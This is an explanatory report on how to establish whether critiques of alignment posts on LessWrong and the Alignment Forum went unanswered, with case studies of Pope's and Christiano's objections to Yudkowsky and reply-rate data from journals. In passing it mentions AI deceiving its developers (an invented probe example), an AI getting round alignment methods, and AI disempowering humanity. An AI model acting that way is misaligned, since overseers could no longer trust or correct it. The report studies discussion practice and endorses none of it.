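# Critiques that go unanswered in alignment forum discussions

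## What counts as an unanswered critique

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it first appears publicly as posts on two linked websites. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a public discussion site, in 2009. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is a members' forum for alignment research whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Critics respond on the same sites, either in a comment on the post or in a reply post, which is a separate post that criticises or answers the earlier one.

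A critique counts as unanswered if it is substantive and a stated search finds no public answer from the criticized author. Applying this definition takes some knowledge of how the two sites work, because their design affects what an author sees and what a search can find.

### How posts, comments and votes work

Anyone with an account can write a post on LessWrong. Moderators look over every new post but don't referee it. According to LessWrong's FAQ, they mostly sort posts into spam, personal blogposts and frontpage posts, which the site shows to everyone by default. They may also reject a newcomer's work as a poor fit for the site.

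The Alignment Forum is harder to post on. Its *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, gives the membership as about 50 to 100 people, who can post and comment without review. Anyone else can submit a text and gets a decision within three days. In the meantime, the text is up on LessWrong, where people can discuss it and its author can keep editing it.

Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum is automatically copied to LessWrong, but a non-member's comment on LessWrong reaches the Forum only if a member promotes it or replies to it from the Forum. The Forum's copy of a discussion can therefore lack some comments, and these will tend to be ones that no member answered. Somebody who looks for unanswered critiques only on the Alignment Forum will miss some of them.

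Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently the site shows them. LessWrong asks people to use an upvote for "I want to see more of this". Users with more karma cast heavier votes, and anyone can cast a strong vote, so a high score may come from relatively few readers. Since 2022, readers have also been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment, which doesn't affect its karma. *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* argues for separating the two votes because many people upvoted only what they agreed with, which gave a strong advantage to arguments for conclusions readers already held. A critique with high karma and low agreement is therefore one that readers found worth having but mostly did not accept, and neither score shows whether the author has replied.

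Some criticism appears only outside the comment thread. In *Feature wish list for LessWrong* a user asked for links back from later posts, so that people could find replies that were not comments, and remarked that users had shifted from comments towards posts since the old version of the site. LessWrong later added pingbacks, which are automatic links under a post to later posts and comments that cite it. When the feature was still experimental, LessWrong displayed only the five pingbacks with the most karma, while GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the same material, displayed all of them. On GreaterWrong the pingbacks under *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, an announcement of tools for authors, run from February 2018 to May 2026. A reply post that mentions its target by name without linking to it will not appear in the list.

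The tools in that announcement let authors moderate the discussion under their own posts. Under the FAQ's current thresholds, authors need more than 50 karma to do this on personal blogposts and more than 2,000 to do it on frontpage posts. They can delete a comment, delete a whole thread without a trace, or ban a user from commenting. The commenter gets a private message with the deleted text, and the site keeps a public moderation log. A banned critic can still write a reply post, as a moderator pointed out in the discussion of the announcement. Because authors can remove or block criticism, a thread with no visible objections is weak evidence that nobody objected.

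Nobody in this arrangement is responsible for getting authors to reply. The FAQ's list of moderators' duties covers spam, new users, the choice of featured posts and the civility of discussions, but not unanswered objections. LessWrong users have long disagreed about whether authors owe a reply anyway. In medicine, by contrast, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires journals to give readers a way to respond to articles and says authors are obliged to respond to substantive criticisms, according to *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus*, a bibliometric study.

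But journals also limit the criticism they print. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the policies of 330 journals and found that 207 accepted post-publication critiques. Among journals with numerical limits, the medians were 1,000 words and 12 weeks from publication, and the strictest limits were 175 words and two weeks. A critic on LessWrong can write at length and years later, so the forum publishes far more criticism than a journal would, but authors don't have to answer any of it.

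### Which critiques are substantive

A critique is substantive if, were it correct, it would invalidate a claim or make it less reliable. This definition comes from research on online letters to the BMJ, a medical journal. *What do letters to the editor publish about randomized controlled trials?* defines the term more narrowly, as a problem that suggests fatal flaws in a study's design. The broader definition suits a forum better because many alignment posts argue from analogy, a toy model or a handful of experiments. An objection that moves such a claim from likely to doubtful matters to readers even if it doesn't refute the claim.

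The test is what would follow if the critic were right, so a critique can meet it even if the critic is wrong. A reader can often apply the test long before knowing which side is right.

In an invented example, a post's author trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The author reports that the probe separates the model's lies from its honest answers 95% of the time on questions kept out of the training data, and concludes that developers could use such probes to catch a deceptive model.

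One commenter writes that every lie in the data came from a prompt telling the model to lie, and that the test questions had the same prompts. The probe may have learned to spot the instruction rather than the lie. If so, the 95% is weak evidence about a model that deceives without being told to, and the conclusion loses most of its support, which makes this critique substantive.

A second commenter asks which layer of the network the activations came from. This is a request for clarification and asserts nothing about the claim. Another disputes the wording, preferring "false output" to "lie" because "lie" suggests intent. Someone else says the author has plainly never trained a serious model, which is hostile but has no bearing on whether the probe is reliable.

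These categories overlap, so a reader has to judge a comment by what it implies rather than by its form. If the author answers the question about layers by saying that she tried all of them and reported the one that scored best on the test questions, the 95% figure is probably too high, and a follow-up comment pointing this out would be substantive. The quarrel over "lie" also becomes substantive if the commenter adds that the experiment measured only falsehood while the conclusion is about deception. Rudeness doesn't affect whether a critique counts. If the hostile commenter had also named the flaw in the prompts, the objection would have counted despite the insult.

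Before calling a critique substantive, it helps to complete the sentence "if this objection holds, then the claim..." in writing. A forum has no editor to make that judgement for readers, and two careful people will sometimes judge differently. If they have written the sentence down, they can at least see where they disagree.

### Forms an answer can take

The clearest answer to a critique is a direct reply to the comment. The probe post's author might write that she reran the test without the instruction and got 91%, or that the objection fails because the honest answers had equally elaborate prompts.

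Other answers appear away from the critique. The author may answer the objection months later in a new post, perhaps without naming the critic. She may link to an earlier text, and if that text does address the same point, the link is a full answer, however short. She may also edit the original post, adding the missing experiment or narrowing the conclusion to models under instruction. Unless she marks the edit, later readers can easily overlook it and find the critic objecting to a sentence that no longer exists.

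A concession such as "You're right, the result doesn't support my conclusion" also counts as an answer, though the post may still need to be corrected.

Sometimes someone other than the post's author answers a critique. Another researcher might, for example, run the missing experiment and report the result in the thread. For a reader who wants to know whether probes detect lies, this may be more useful than anything the author could write. But it does not show what the author thinks, and she may hold the claim for different reasons. The critique therefore still counts as unanswered by the author unless she publicly endorses the third-party answer. A fair description of the critique as unanswered also mentions that someone else has answered it.

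A critique can receive a reply and still go unanswered if the reply doesn't address the objection. *COMPare*, a study of 58 clinical trials, looked at how researchers responded to letters pointing out that they had misreported their planned outcomes. The researchers engaged at length where journals printed the letters, but their replies commonly included inaccurate statements, personal criticism, distraction and denial. The COMPare team was judging replies to its own letters, and in the BMJ research critics rated authors' replies more harshly than editors did. Still, the distinction between a reply and an answer holds. If the probe post's author responds to the objection about prompts by saying that the probe also works on two larger models, she has replied without addressing the objection.

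An answer has to address the step in the argument that the critique attacks, but it does not have to be correct or satisfy the critic. If either were required, a critique would remain "unanswered" for as long as the disagreement lasted, and the term would just mean "disputed".

### The states of a critique

At any given time, a critique is in one of seven states, which differ in what the author has done and how much of it an outsider can see.

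| State | What the author has done | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen | Has not come across the critique | Nothing |
| Seen and ignored | Has read it and written nothing | Nothing |
| Acknowledged only | Has thanked the critic or signalled having read it | A sign of reading, with no position on the objection |
| Partly answered | Has dealt with one part of the objection | An answer that leaves a remainder |
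| Answered elsewhere | Has dealt with it in another post, another thread or an edit | Nothing in the thread, unless somebody adds a link |
| Declined with a reason | Has said that no answer will come, and why | The refusal and its grounds |
| Answered | Has met the objection or conceded it in the thread | The answer |

The first three states all count as unanswered. So does the remainder of a partly answered critique, which is best stated separately. If the author shows that the probe works on trivia questions without the instruction, but the critic also asked about questions on the model's own plans, only the second point is still open. An answer given elsewhere counts once somebody finds it. A critique that the author has declined to answer is slightly different. Nobody has addressed the objection on its merits, but the critic knows its status, so "declined, for lack of time" is more accurate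 than "unanswered".

Some of LessWrong's one-click reactions correspond roughly to these states. In the November 2025 list, "I Saw This" is a bare acknowledgement. "Changed My Mind" is a concession, and a narrower version applies only to a particular point. "Already addressed" is a claim that an answer exists earlier in the post or thread, but the reader still has to find it. "Bowing Out" means that someone is leaving the thread without giving a reason, so on its own it isn't a reasoned refusal. "Nitpick" comes closer because it is at least a claim that the point is relatively unimportant. "Question Answered" is a signal for the person who asked.

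The list has no reaction to show that a reply is still to come. When the site was trying out reactions in 2023, a commenter in *In a world where we have reacts, do you prefer to keep* said that threads often ended without people knowing why, and suggested additions to address this. Commenters there discussed a reaction reading "I plan to respond later" and a page where users could find the comments they had marked with it. Without such a reaction, readers can't tell an author who intends to answer next month from one who never will, unless the author writes a comment to say so.

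### A finding about a search

Two rows of the table have the same entry in the last column, and the entry in a third is nearly the same. An outsider who finds no reply beneath the objection about prompts cannot tell whether the author missed it, read it and didn't reply, or answered it in a post that nobody has linked.

An author can easily miss a critique. LessWrong lets authors switch off notifications of responses to their posts and comments. GreaterWrong collapses comments from users the reader has chosen to ignore. A reply post produces no pingback unless it links to the original. The author may also have satisfied the critic in a private message, which leaves no public record.

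"Unanswered" therefore means that a search of certain places, up to a certain date, found no answer. For the probe post, the report might say that as of 1 October there was no answer by the author in the comments on either site, in the pingbacks, or in her later posts. Anyone can check that statement, and a single link to a reply would disprove it. Saying that she ignored the objection would also mean claiming that she read the comment and chose not to answer it. Failing to find a reply can't establish either of those things. That would take other evidence, such as a remark of her own that she had seen the comment.

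## How to establish that an author has not answered

A search for an author's answer to a critique on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum should cover six kinds of place. It makes sense to start under the critique and work outwards, because answers further away take longer to find. Writing down the critique's date and the step in the argument it attacks before starting helps the searcher avoid mistaking a remark on the same subject for an answer.

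### The search, in order

The first step is to read the whole comment thread, sorted by date. For a reply post this means two threads, one under the reply and one under the original. Otherwise, comments with high karma tend to come first, and a short, late reply from the author may have little karma and be easy to miss. Even when sorted by date, replies stay nested beneath the comment they respond to, so an answer written in June can sit under a comment from March. LessWrong also shortens some comments in long threads, so the safest method is to expand everything and then search the page for the author's username. This finds direct replies and concessions, as well as answers the author gave to someone else who raised the same objection.

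The next step is to check other copies of the post, since an answer may appear under only one of them. For an Alignment Forum post, the first copy to check is on LessWrong, where the thread is usually fuller, but there may be others. For example, alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, appeared on both sites, and somebody then linked it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it could collect more comments. This step also includes checking LessWrong's moderation log, since a missing comment may have been deleted.

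The third step is to check edits and pingbacks. Comparing the post with an archived copy will show any changes the author did not mark. Critics sometimes record an answer by editing their own post, so that post should be checked too. Pingbacks may lead to the critic's follow-ups, where the author may have replied.

The searcher then checks what the author has written since the critique. LessWrong gathers each user's comments on one page, such as *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*. Searching it for the critic's name finds the easy cases. Searching for the terms of the argument finds answers that don't name the critic, but also many passages that only restate the disputed claim. For example, in a comment from 2024 or later, Yudkowsky wrote that "nobody has a way of getting an AI to point at anything", a view critics had attacked in 2023. The comment shows that he still held this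 view, but it doesn't address the critics' reasons, so it isn't an answer.

The fifth step covers newsletters, podcasts and social media, and it is the hardest to do well. Yudkowsky once tweeted the three projects he thought most important, and the list reached a LessWrong discussion only because another user copied it into a comment. In a different discussion, a user linked to an exchange on X about how strong the case against solving alignment is. Someone who searched only the forums would have missed both if users hadn't copied or linked to them there. Checking a podcast with no transcript means listening to all of it, so most searches will be incomplete here, and anyone reporting one should list the sources they covered.

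Third-party answers are the last to check for, and they can appear long after the original post. LessWrong users review older posts every year, and a post becomes eligible only at the end of the year after it was published. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a response to Christiano's 2022 post, came out of that review, so a search in the first few months after his post would have missed it.

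### What stays out of sight

Even a complete search misses private conversations, as well as any half-finished reply in the author's drafts folder.

People sometimes draft responses without publishing them. Under Christiano's post, a commenter said he had privately written his own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, which overlapped heavily with Christiano's. He also guessed that other readers had spent the past week drafting rebuttals and were now wondering whether to post them. A search could not have found his list before he mentioned it, and it could not find an author's unpublished answer either.

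The critic is likely to know about any private reply, so it is sensible to ask her before publishing a finding. If she says the author answered by email, the critique still has no public answer, but it would be wrong to call the author silent.

### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky, 2023

In early 2023 Yudkowsky argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, responded that March with a LessWrong post of more than 9,000 words, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which goes through the podcast claim by claim. Pope explained in the comments that he had been working on a reply to every argument for doom he had heard, which would have been perhaps three times as long, but he kept getting discouraged and answered the podcast so that he would finish something.

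Yudkowsky commented that Pope's post was "kinda long". He asked for its strongest point and said that, if he had time, he might use it as a sample to judge whether the rest would hold up. He also wondered why Pope had replied to an off-the-cuff podcast when more detailed versions of the arguments existed.

Pope suggested that Yudkowsky answer whichever of two objections he had time for. Pope was surest of his objection about whether AI systems improve themselves. He most wanted a response to the other, much longer one, about analogies between evolution and AI training.

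Yudkowsky answered Pope's point about self-improvement. On the podcast, he had contrasted current AI with a system that "gets smarter as you run it", as people do over their lives. Pope took this to be about training and objected that models plainly get smarter as developers train them and even get better at learning from new data. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him, and closed with "And that's that, I guess." He said he had meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, does not get smarter each time somebody runs it.

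Pope accepted Yudkowsky's correction and said the intended reading had not occurred to him. He added the correction to his post, along with a new argument that the clarified claim was also wrong. He wrote that developers usually separate a model's training from its use, but don't have to. DeepMind could have programmed AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, to learn during games as well as between them. Other researchers had already built systems that learn while running, without huge gains. Pope concluded that continuous learning was not an untapped source of improvement that might suddenly carry AI past human ability. Yudkowsky did not reply to this version in the thread.

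Yudkowsky did write one more comment about the choice of target. He suggested that people who wanted to grapple with his ideas should pick one item from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Pope answered that he had already done this seven months earlier, in a post on item 16, which is about evolution. That post had since drawn less than 5% as many comments as the new post had received in a day. There is no reply from Yudkowsky to that either.

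#### How other users took it

Much of the discussion that followed was about Yudkowsky's manner. One user called his first comment enraging. This user wrote that people in the alignment community often complained that critics ignored their arguments, and that this critic had engaged with them. A user who had donated to Yudkowsky's institute was so disappointed that he slightly lowered his estimate of the probability of doom. Others thought Yudkowsky should have sent his request to Pope privately.

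Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that he had debated critics at length before, including Christiano, and that answering one point was better than answering none. One of them distinguished between refusing to engage with serious critics and declining to respond to every serious criticism. Another thought it was better for Yudkowsky to ask Pope publicly, rather than privately, to pick a point, because readers could see that Pope had made the choice. If Yudkowsky had chosen a passage himself and said that Pope misread it, readers might have suspected him of choosing the weakest point.

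One commenter, writing at greater length, took a position between these. He thought Pope was really addressing the podcast's audience, so the post did not require an answer from Yudkowsky. But he also thought Yudkowsky would have been wiser to say nothing than to respond without engaging fully. Someone else opened a prediction market to help decide whether the post was worth Yudkowsky's time.

Someone searching for an author's answer can skim most of this. It shows how the exchange looked to others, but it affects the finding only where somebody links to an answer.

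#### The state of each objection

Pope's post contains about 13 objections, depending on how one groups them. They date from 2023 and concern the AI systems of that time. The table shows the status of each objection and, where there was one, a reply from another user. It does not indicate who was right.

| Pope's objection | Yudkowsky's answer in the thread | A reply from another user |
|---|---|---|
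| Current methods will probably lead to general AI, and new techniques won't make existing alignment methods useless | None found | Current methods don't reliably enforce good behaviour, and nobody knows what reasoning they produce |
| Humans have a general way of learning and are not narrowly fitted to ancestral tasks | None found | Differences in early experience can't explain why some people are geniuses |
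| An AI can be dangerous without beating humanity at every mental task | None found | Yudkowsky probably agrees, since the host had asked him what superintelligence means |
| The AIs people are likely to build will resemble humans more than "the space of minds" suggests | None found | This picture is compatible with Yudkowsky's |
| Duplicating a strawberry is a bad test of alignment, because no human comes to value only one such thing | None found | The strawberry is a task for the AI, not its whole set of values |
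| Evolution's failure to make humans pursue genetic fitness says little about AI training | None found | Evolution and learning within a lifetime can both count as training |
| A model that predicts text does not therefore want to predict text | None found | Yudkowsky had called his claim a wild guess |
| Giving AI good values is unlike computer security, where an opponent looks for flaws | None found | A capable AI may itself think about how to get round the method |
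| Yudkowsky's record gives no reason to trust his sense of which research is hard | None found | Pope misread some of the old remarks, though one example does count against Yudkowsky |
| Learning that he is wrong about something should make Yudkowsky more hopeful | None found | He meant that mistakes in a design usually make it work worse |
| Rapid progress at Go does not imply rapid progress in general ability | None found | None found |
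| AI systems already improve through training, and can learn while running | Partly answered: he corrected Pope's reading, but did not address the revised objection | None found |
| In alignment it is rarely clear that somebody has "broken" a proposal, as it is in cryptography | None found | One of Pope's examples is indeed unsettled |

In the previous section's terms, the objection about self-improvement is partly answered. Yudkowsky's reply answers Pope's original objection by showing that Pope was attacking a claim Yudkowsky says he never made. Pope's revised objection remains open.

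The other 12 objections are harder to classify. Yudkowsky had plainly seen the post, but his comment about its length doesn't show that he read the passage on Go or the one on strawberries, so an outsider can't tell whether he saw any particular objection and ignored it. "Declined with a reason" is closer, since he mentioned the length of the post, his limited time and the informality of the podcast. But he never wrote that he would not answer the rest, and his closing remark could mean that he was finished or only that he considered the sample point settled. The evidence supports "No answer found", with his stated reservations recorded beside it.

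It is also harder to tell whether an author has answered an objection when someone else links to the author's earlier work. Pope opposed the comparison with computer security partly by arguing that the way humans acquire values is a better guide to AI. Another user responded with a link to an older essay by Yudkowsky about whether raising children is a guide to giving an AI goals. If Yudkowsky had posted the link, the searcher would only need to check whether the essay meets Pope's argument. Since someone else posted it, the searcher also has to consider whether Yudkowsky would still rely on an essay he wrote years before. The link is worth recording, but it isn't enough to classify the objection as "answered elsewhere".

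The third-party answers are part of a continuing argument. The same user went through much of Pope's post almost section by section, and Pope replied to several of his comments. They exchanged long explanations about evolution without agreeing. Comments from two other users led Pope to add a note saying that he had overclaimed when he compared text prediction with human vision. Pope later wrote that he would try to deal with all the remaining comments in about two weeks, so on some points the critic had yet to reply.

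#### Whether Yudkowsky "doesn't respond"

In a later discussion, one user complained that nobody engages with Yudkowsky's arguments. Another user offered Pope's post as a counterexample and added that Yudkowsky "basically just doesn't respond, to a rounding error".

This is defensible as a statement about coverage. Yudkowsky answered one of about 13 objections, in two sentences, and the thread contains no response from him to the part Pope most wanted him to read. But someone who had read only the later comment would probably think Yudkowsky had dismissed Pope completely, when in fact he gave a relevant answer to the point Pope had presented as his strongest, and Pope changed the post because of it. A fairer summary would be that Yudkowsky corrected Pope on one point that Pope had chosen, and that a search of the thread finds no answer to the revised version or to the other objections.

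That summary is not much longer than the original remark, and it gives a defender of Yudkowsky something definite to disprove.

### Christiano's reply post, 2022

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is partly a response to Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*. It opens with points of agreement, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. The disagreements include how much researchers could learn from trial and error before facing an AI able to take over, how suddenly such an AI would arrive, and whether preventing catastrophe would require one decisive act by whoever first built a safe system. Yudkowsky's case for near-certain doom would be weaker if Christiano were right about these points.

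A shorter check began with the prominent thread started by the commenter who had kept his disagreements private. There, Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had written the list privately, wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano had done so, and urged those who thought they had solutions to speak up. In a second comment, he suggested that anyone who writes such a list and doesn't publish it must fear criticism from more people than just him. Both comments are about why people keep quiet, and neither addresses any of Christiano's disagreements.

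Yudkowsky left two comments under the post, both in reply to other comments, but neither answered the objection. Someone who only searched for his username might have concluded that he had answered it, and someone who read only the top-level comments might have concluded that he never commented. It is therefore necessary to compare each comment with the objection.

Other people did respond on the substance. One commenter gave his own view of the points on Christiano's list and said that doing so had moved him towards Christiano on some of them. The later *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two men as representing opposite sides of a longer debate.

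Christiano's case is less clear-cut than Pope's because he and Yudkowsky had already argued at length in public, in discussions published in 2021. Christiano's 2022 post may therefore repeat some objections that Yudkowsky had already answered. This check shows at most that Yudkowsky did not answer the post in one thread. It would be premature to list Christiano's disagreements as unanswered until somebody has compared the post with the 2021 discussions point by point.

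### A model entry

The entry below records the search on Pope's post. It includes the places nobody checked, so that a reader who wants to overturn the finding knows where to look first.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Critique | Quintin Pope, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, LessWrong, March 2023; about 13 objections |
| Author whose answer is sought | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
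| Date of search | October 2026, using stored copies of the pages |
| Searched | LessWrong thread of 230 comments, some of them shortened; Yudkowsky's exchange with Pope on GreaterWrong; marked edits to Pope's post; recent entries on Yudkowsky's comment page, in a copy from November 2025 |
| Not searched | Any Alignment Forum copy; pingbacks; Yudkowsky's older comments and his later posts; newsletters, podcasts and X; the prediction market about the post |
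| Found from the author | A correction of Pope's reading on self-improvement; a request for the strongest point; a suggestion to address *A List of Lethalities* instead |
| State | Self-improvement: partly answered, with Pope's revised objection open. Other 12 objections: no answer found in the places searched |
| Reservations the author stated | The post was long, his time was limited, and the podcast was a simplified presentation |
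| Third-party answers | Replies from other users to most of the objections, several of which Pope disputed |
| Private answers | Unknown; nobody asked Pope or Yudkowsky |

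## How often critics get no reply

Nobody seems to know how often critics on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum go unanswered. Searches of the web and preprints in October 2026 found no systematic count of author replies on either site. The only sample they found covers six posts, and the commenter who drew it was mainly looking for something else. Researchers have studied medical journals more closely, but their figures for a single journal range from 3% to 99% of published letters, so it matters what each figure counts.

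### What the forums offer

Responses to well-known critiques have varied. Yudkowsky answered little of Pope's post. But when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote a very critical assessment of Yudkowsky's institute, Yudkowsky and the institute's director thanked him and agreed that many of his criticisms had merit.

The sample of six posts came out of an argument about the Sequences, Yudkowsky's early essays on rationality and related subjects. One LessWrong user complained that nobody had gone back to answer the good objections that well-informed people had left in the comments. Another commenter doubted this and picked essays at random from the list of original Sequences. For each essay, the commenter started at a random point in the comments and looked for the next substantial objection, going back to the top if necessary.

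Three of the six essays had drawn little real disagreement, although the commenter admitted to not looking closely at the few objections under one of them. The other three had each drawn an objection worth recording:

- Under "Timeless Identity", a user wrote that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, because nobody thinks that being the same person depends on keeping the same atoms. The commenter found this weak and saw no sign of a correction.
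- Under "The Sacred Mundane", a user disputed the claim that religion without its factual errors is just vagueness, since an urge towards heroic goodness would also remain. The commenter thought this reasonable and was sorry that it had received little attention.
- Under "The Proper Use of Doubt", a few readers argued that a doubt can be valuable even if nobody ever resolves it. The commenter thought they were probably right, but on a side issue.

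The commenter concluded that no objection in the sample demolished anything important, that no major criticism had been neglected, and that finding such a case would take more effort than they wanted to spend. This is a fair but small test of whether the threads are full of devastating objections. It provides almost no evidence about reply rates, because the commenter noted whether an objection had led to a correction or attracted attention, but not whether Yudkowsky had replied to it. One person made all the judgements, and most of the essays are not about alignment.

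The complainant eventually offered an example of their own, an objection to Yudkowsky's case for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and said they had never seen a relevant refutation. The other commenter looked it up and found that various people had politely offered counterarguments. Both statements can be true, because the complainant may not have considered those counterarguments relevant. Anyone counting answers needs to decide beforehand whether to include replies that the critic may consider irrelevant.

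The site statistics found in the searches cover volume. *History of LessWrong*, for example, graphs how many people post and comment. An answer to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters* estimates around 400 commenters and 1,000 to 2,000 comments a week. That is 50,000 to 100,000 comments a year, far too many to read in full but easy enough to sample.

Researchers have made larger counts on Reddit. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, with five Reddit communities on subjects such as philosophy, science and building computers. Their software treated a reply as a challenge if it contained a phrase like "source?" or "that's wrong". The challenged user posted again somewhere below the challenge 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook.

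People who return to a thread after being challenged may still not answer the challenge, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for what they call repair, meaning a clarification, a correction, supporting evidence, or an apology with some adjustment. When they searched for set phrases such as "to clarify" and "fair point", they found a direct repair after 2.6% of the Reddit challenges. They then had two language models judge a sample of 500 challenges. One found a substantive repair in 47.4% of them and the other in 22.2%, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of judge. They counted only challenges to comments, not objections made directly to a post.

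The reply rate also depends on which comments are counted. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers political and social posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Of 3,690,687 comments, the original posters answered 542,715 (14.7%), including 38,165 that they credited with changing their view. This rate may understate how often they answered critics, because the total includes every comment, and many were presumably addressed to other commenters or made no argument.

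### Replies in journals

The closest journal equivalent to a forum comment is the BMJ's rapid response, an online letter that appears with the paper. This report takes its definition of a substantive critique from a BMJ study that followed 350 research papers published between October 2005 and September 2007. Of these, 105 (30%) received substantive criticism, and the authors responded in 47 of those cases (45%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 54%). Two editors graded the criticism as minor, moderate or major, and its average severity was the same whether or not the authors replied.

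The authors who replied also dealt no better or worse with severe criticisms than with mild ones. Critics rated the replies less adequate than editors did, with averages of 2.3 and 1.4 on a scale where a higher score meant a less adequate reply. In an editorial about the study, *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, Schriger and Altman (2010) wrote that it reinforced what the few earlier studies had found.

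Critics got replies more often in the sample that Hardwicke and colleagues drew. They took 2,066 research articles from 2018, at journals that accept critiques, and looked in 2021 for any critique linked from the article's page. They found 58 critiques of 39 articles, and the authors had replied to 44 of them, or 76%. In 41 of the 44 replies, the authors said their core claims were unchanged. Four replies included new analyses and two included new data. Only two of the 58 critiques led to a published correction.

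The rate is higher partly because most of the 58 critiques were letters that an editor had chosen to print, and only 13 were web comments. Hardwicke and colleagues report that authors replied more often to letters and commentaries than to web comments, but they don't give separate figures. The sample also draws heavily on the New England Journal of Medicine, which published 18 of the critiques.

An older and larger count shows more clearly how much the journal matters. In *The role of correspondence sections in post-publication peer review*, von Elm, Wandel and Jüni (2009) searched PubMed, the US government's database of medical papers, for letters about articles in leading general medical journals, then checked whether an author's reply followed.

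| Journal | Letters answered, 2002 | Letters answered, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 252 of 325 (77.5%) | 228 of 230 (99.1%) |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 496 of 701 (70.8%) | 609 of 637 (95.6%) |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 99 of 135 (73.3%) | 85 of 103 (82.5%) |
| Archives of Internal Medicine | 64 of 125 (51.2%) | 58 of 81 (71.6%) |
| Lancet | 288 of 747 (38.6%) | 182 of 404 (45.0%) |
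| CMAJ | 112 of 181 (61.9%) | 48 of 109 (44.0%) |
| PLoS Medicine | Not yet founded | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| BMJ | 122 of 817 (14.9%) | 10 of 337 (3.0%) |
| All | 47.3% | 63.4% |

The letters in this table include some that are not critical, because nobody sorted them by content. Von Elm and colleagues report that about half of the letters got a reply, but hardly any of the journals are close to that average. They suggest that some journals ask authors for a reply and others don't.

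The BMJ's 3% reply rate largely reflects where von Elm and colleagues looked. Replies there usually arrived after the editors had picked letters for the print edition, so they appeared only online, where PubMed did not index them. The researchers who read the BMJ's website for an overlapping period found responses to 45% of the papers with substantive criticism. The two figures are hard to compare directly because these researchers counted papers and von Elm and colleagues counted letters, but searching in the wrong place can clearly make authors look almost completely silent.

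At the other end of the table, JAMA's 99% counts only critics whose letters JAMA agreed to print. *COMPare*, for example, reports that JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine rejected all of the team's initial letters, so the researchers behind those trials never had a public criticism to answer. It also reports that The Lancet, which has a far lower reply rate in the table, published 16 of the team's 20 letters, most of them with a reply from the authors.

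von Elm and colleagues had been through something similar. A specialty journal twice rejected a letter of theirs questioning the methods of a published study, and when they emailed the study's authors, the answer did not address their specific concerns. A count of published letters misses that exchange entirely. On LessWrong the same objection would have gone up as a comment, and if the author had not answered it there, it would have lowered the reply rate.

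*What do letters to the editor publish about randomized controlled trials?* reports that only 19% of the substantive criticisms in letters from the BMJ cohort reached the print edition.

### Replies on comment sites

Replies are much rarer on websites where readers comment on papers without going through a journal. The best known is PubPeer, where most commenters are anonymous. Wager and Veitch's *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems* covers every comment posted there up to the end of 2016 about research in the BMJ, the Lancet and BMC Medicine. There were 177 comments on 99 articles, and authors had replied on PubPeer to comments on four of those articles (4%).

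Many of the comments gave authors nothing to answer. A third had little or no text and just linked to another site, and others added information without criticising anything. Comments on 20 articles raised methodological problems, those on five identified errors, and those on four alleged or mentioned fraud. If these were all different articles and all four author responses were about them, authors responded for four of the 29, or 14%, which is still low but more than three times the headline figure. The count may also leave out answers posted elsewhere, since 60% of the comments had been copied from another site, PubMed Commons.

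The pattern was similar on PubMed Commons, which showed comments below the abstracts in PubMed until it closed in 2018. *A Cross-sectional Study of Commenters and Commenting in PubMed, 2014 to 2016* (Vaught, Jordan and Bastian) examined 953 comments from the second half of 2016. Authors commenting on their own papers wrote 180 of these, but only 71 of the 180 were replies. Even if each reply answered a different comment, authors answered at most about 9% of the 773 comments by other people. Here again, nobody separated the criticisms from the other comments.

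Counting every comment by an author as an answer would overstate how often critics get a reply. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* examined 1,482 comments on two sites for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Authors wrote 165 of them, most often to update readers on where the paper would be published.

For LessWrong, the BMJ's 45% is the most useful comparison because it covers only substantive criticism, posted online without having to be selected for print. But BMJ authors had published a formal paper overseen by an editor, while many LessWrong authors are regular commenters who may be more used to replying. About half is a defensible starting guess for the forums, but the evidence here doesn't rule out a quarter or three-quarters.

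### How to count on the forums

A small team could get a better figure by reviewing posts by hand. It would first need a defined set of posts to sample from, such as all alignment posts published on LessWrong in 2023 with at least one comment by someone other than the author. This set includes Alignment Forum posts but excludes posts that drew no comments. It also misses posts that were criticised only in reply posts, unless the team follows the pingbacks to find and add them.

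The team would then draw posts at random and take one substantive critique from each. Taking every critique would let a few long disputes dominate the result, since Pope's post alone contains about 13 objections. The method used on the Sequences, which starts at a random comment and reads forward, favours critiques that follow a long stretch of comments that aren't critiques. In a thread of 20 comments where only the second and the last are critiques, it selects the last one 18 times out of 20. Shuffling the comments first and then reading until a critique turns up gives both critiques the same chance of selection.

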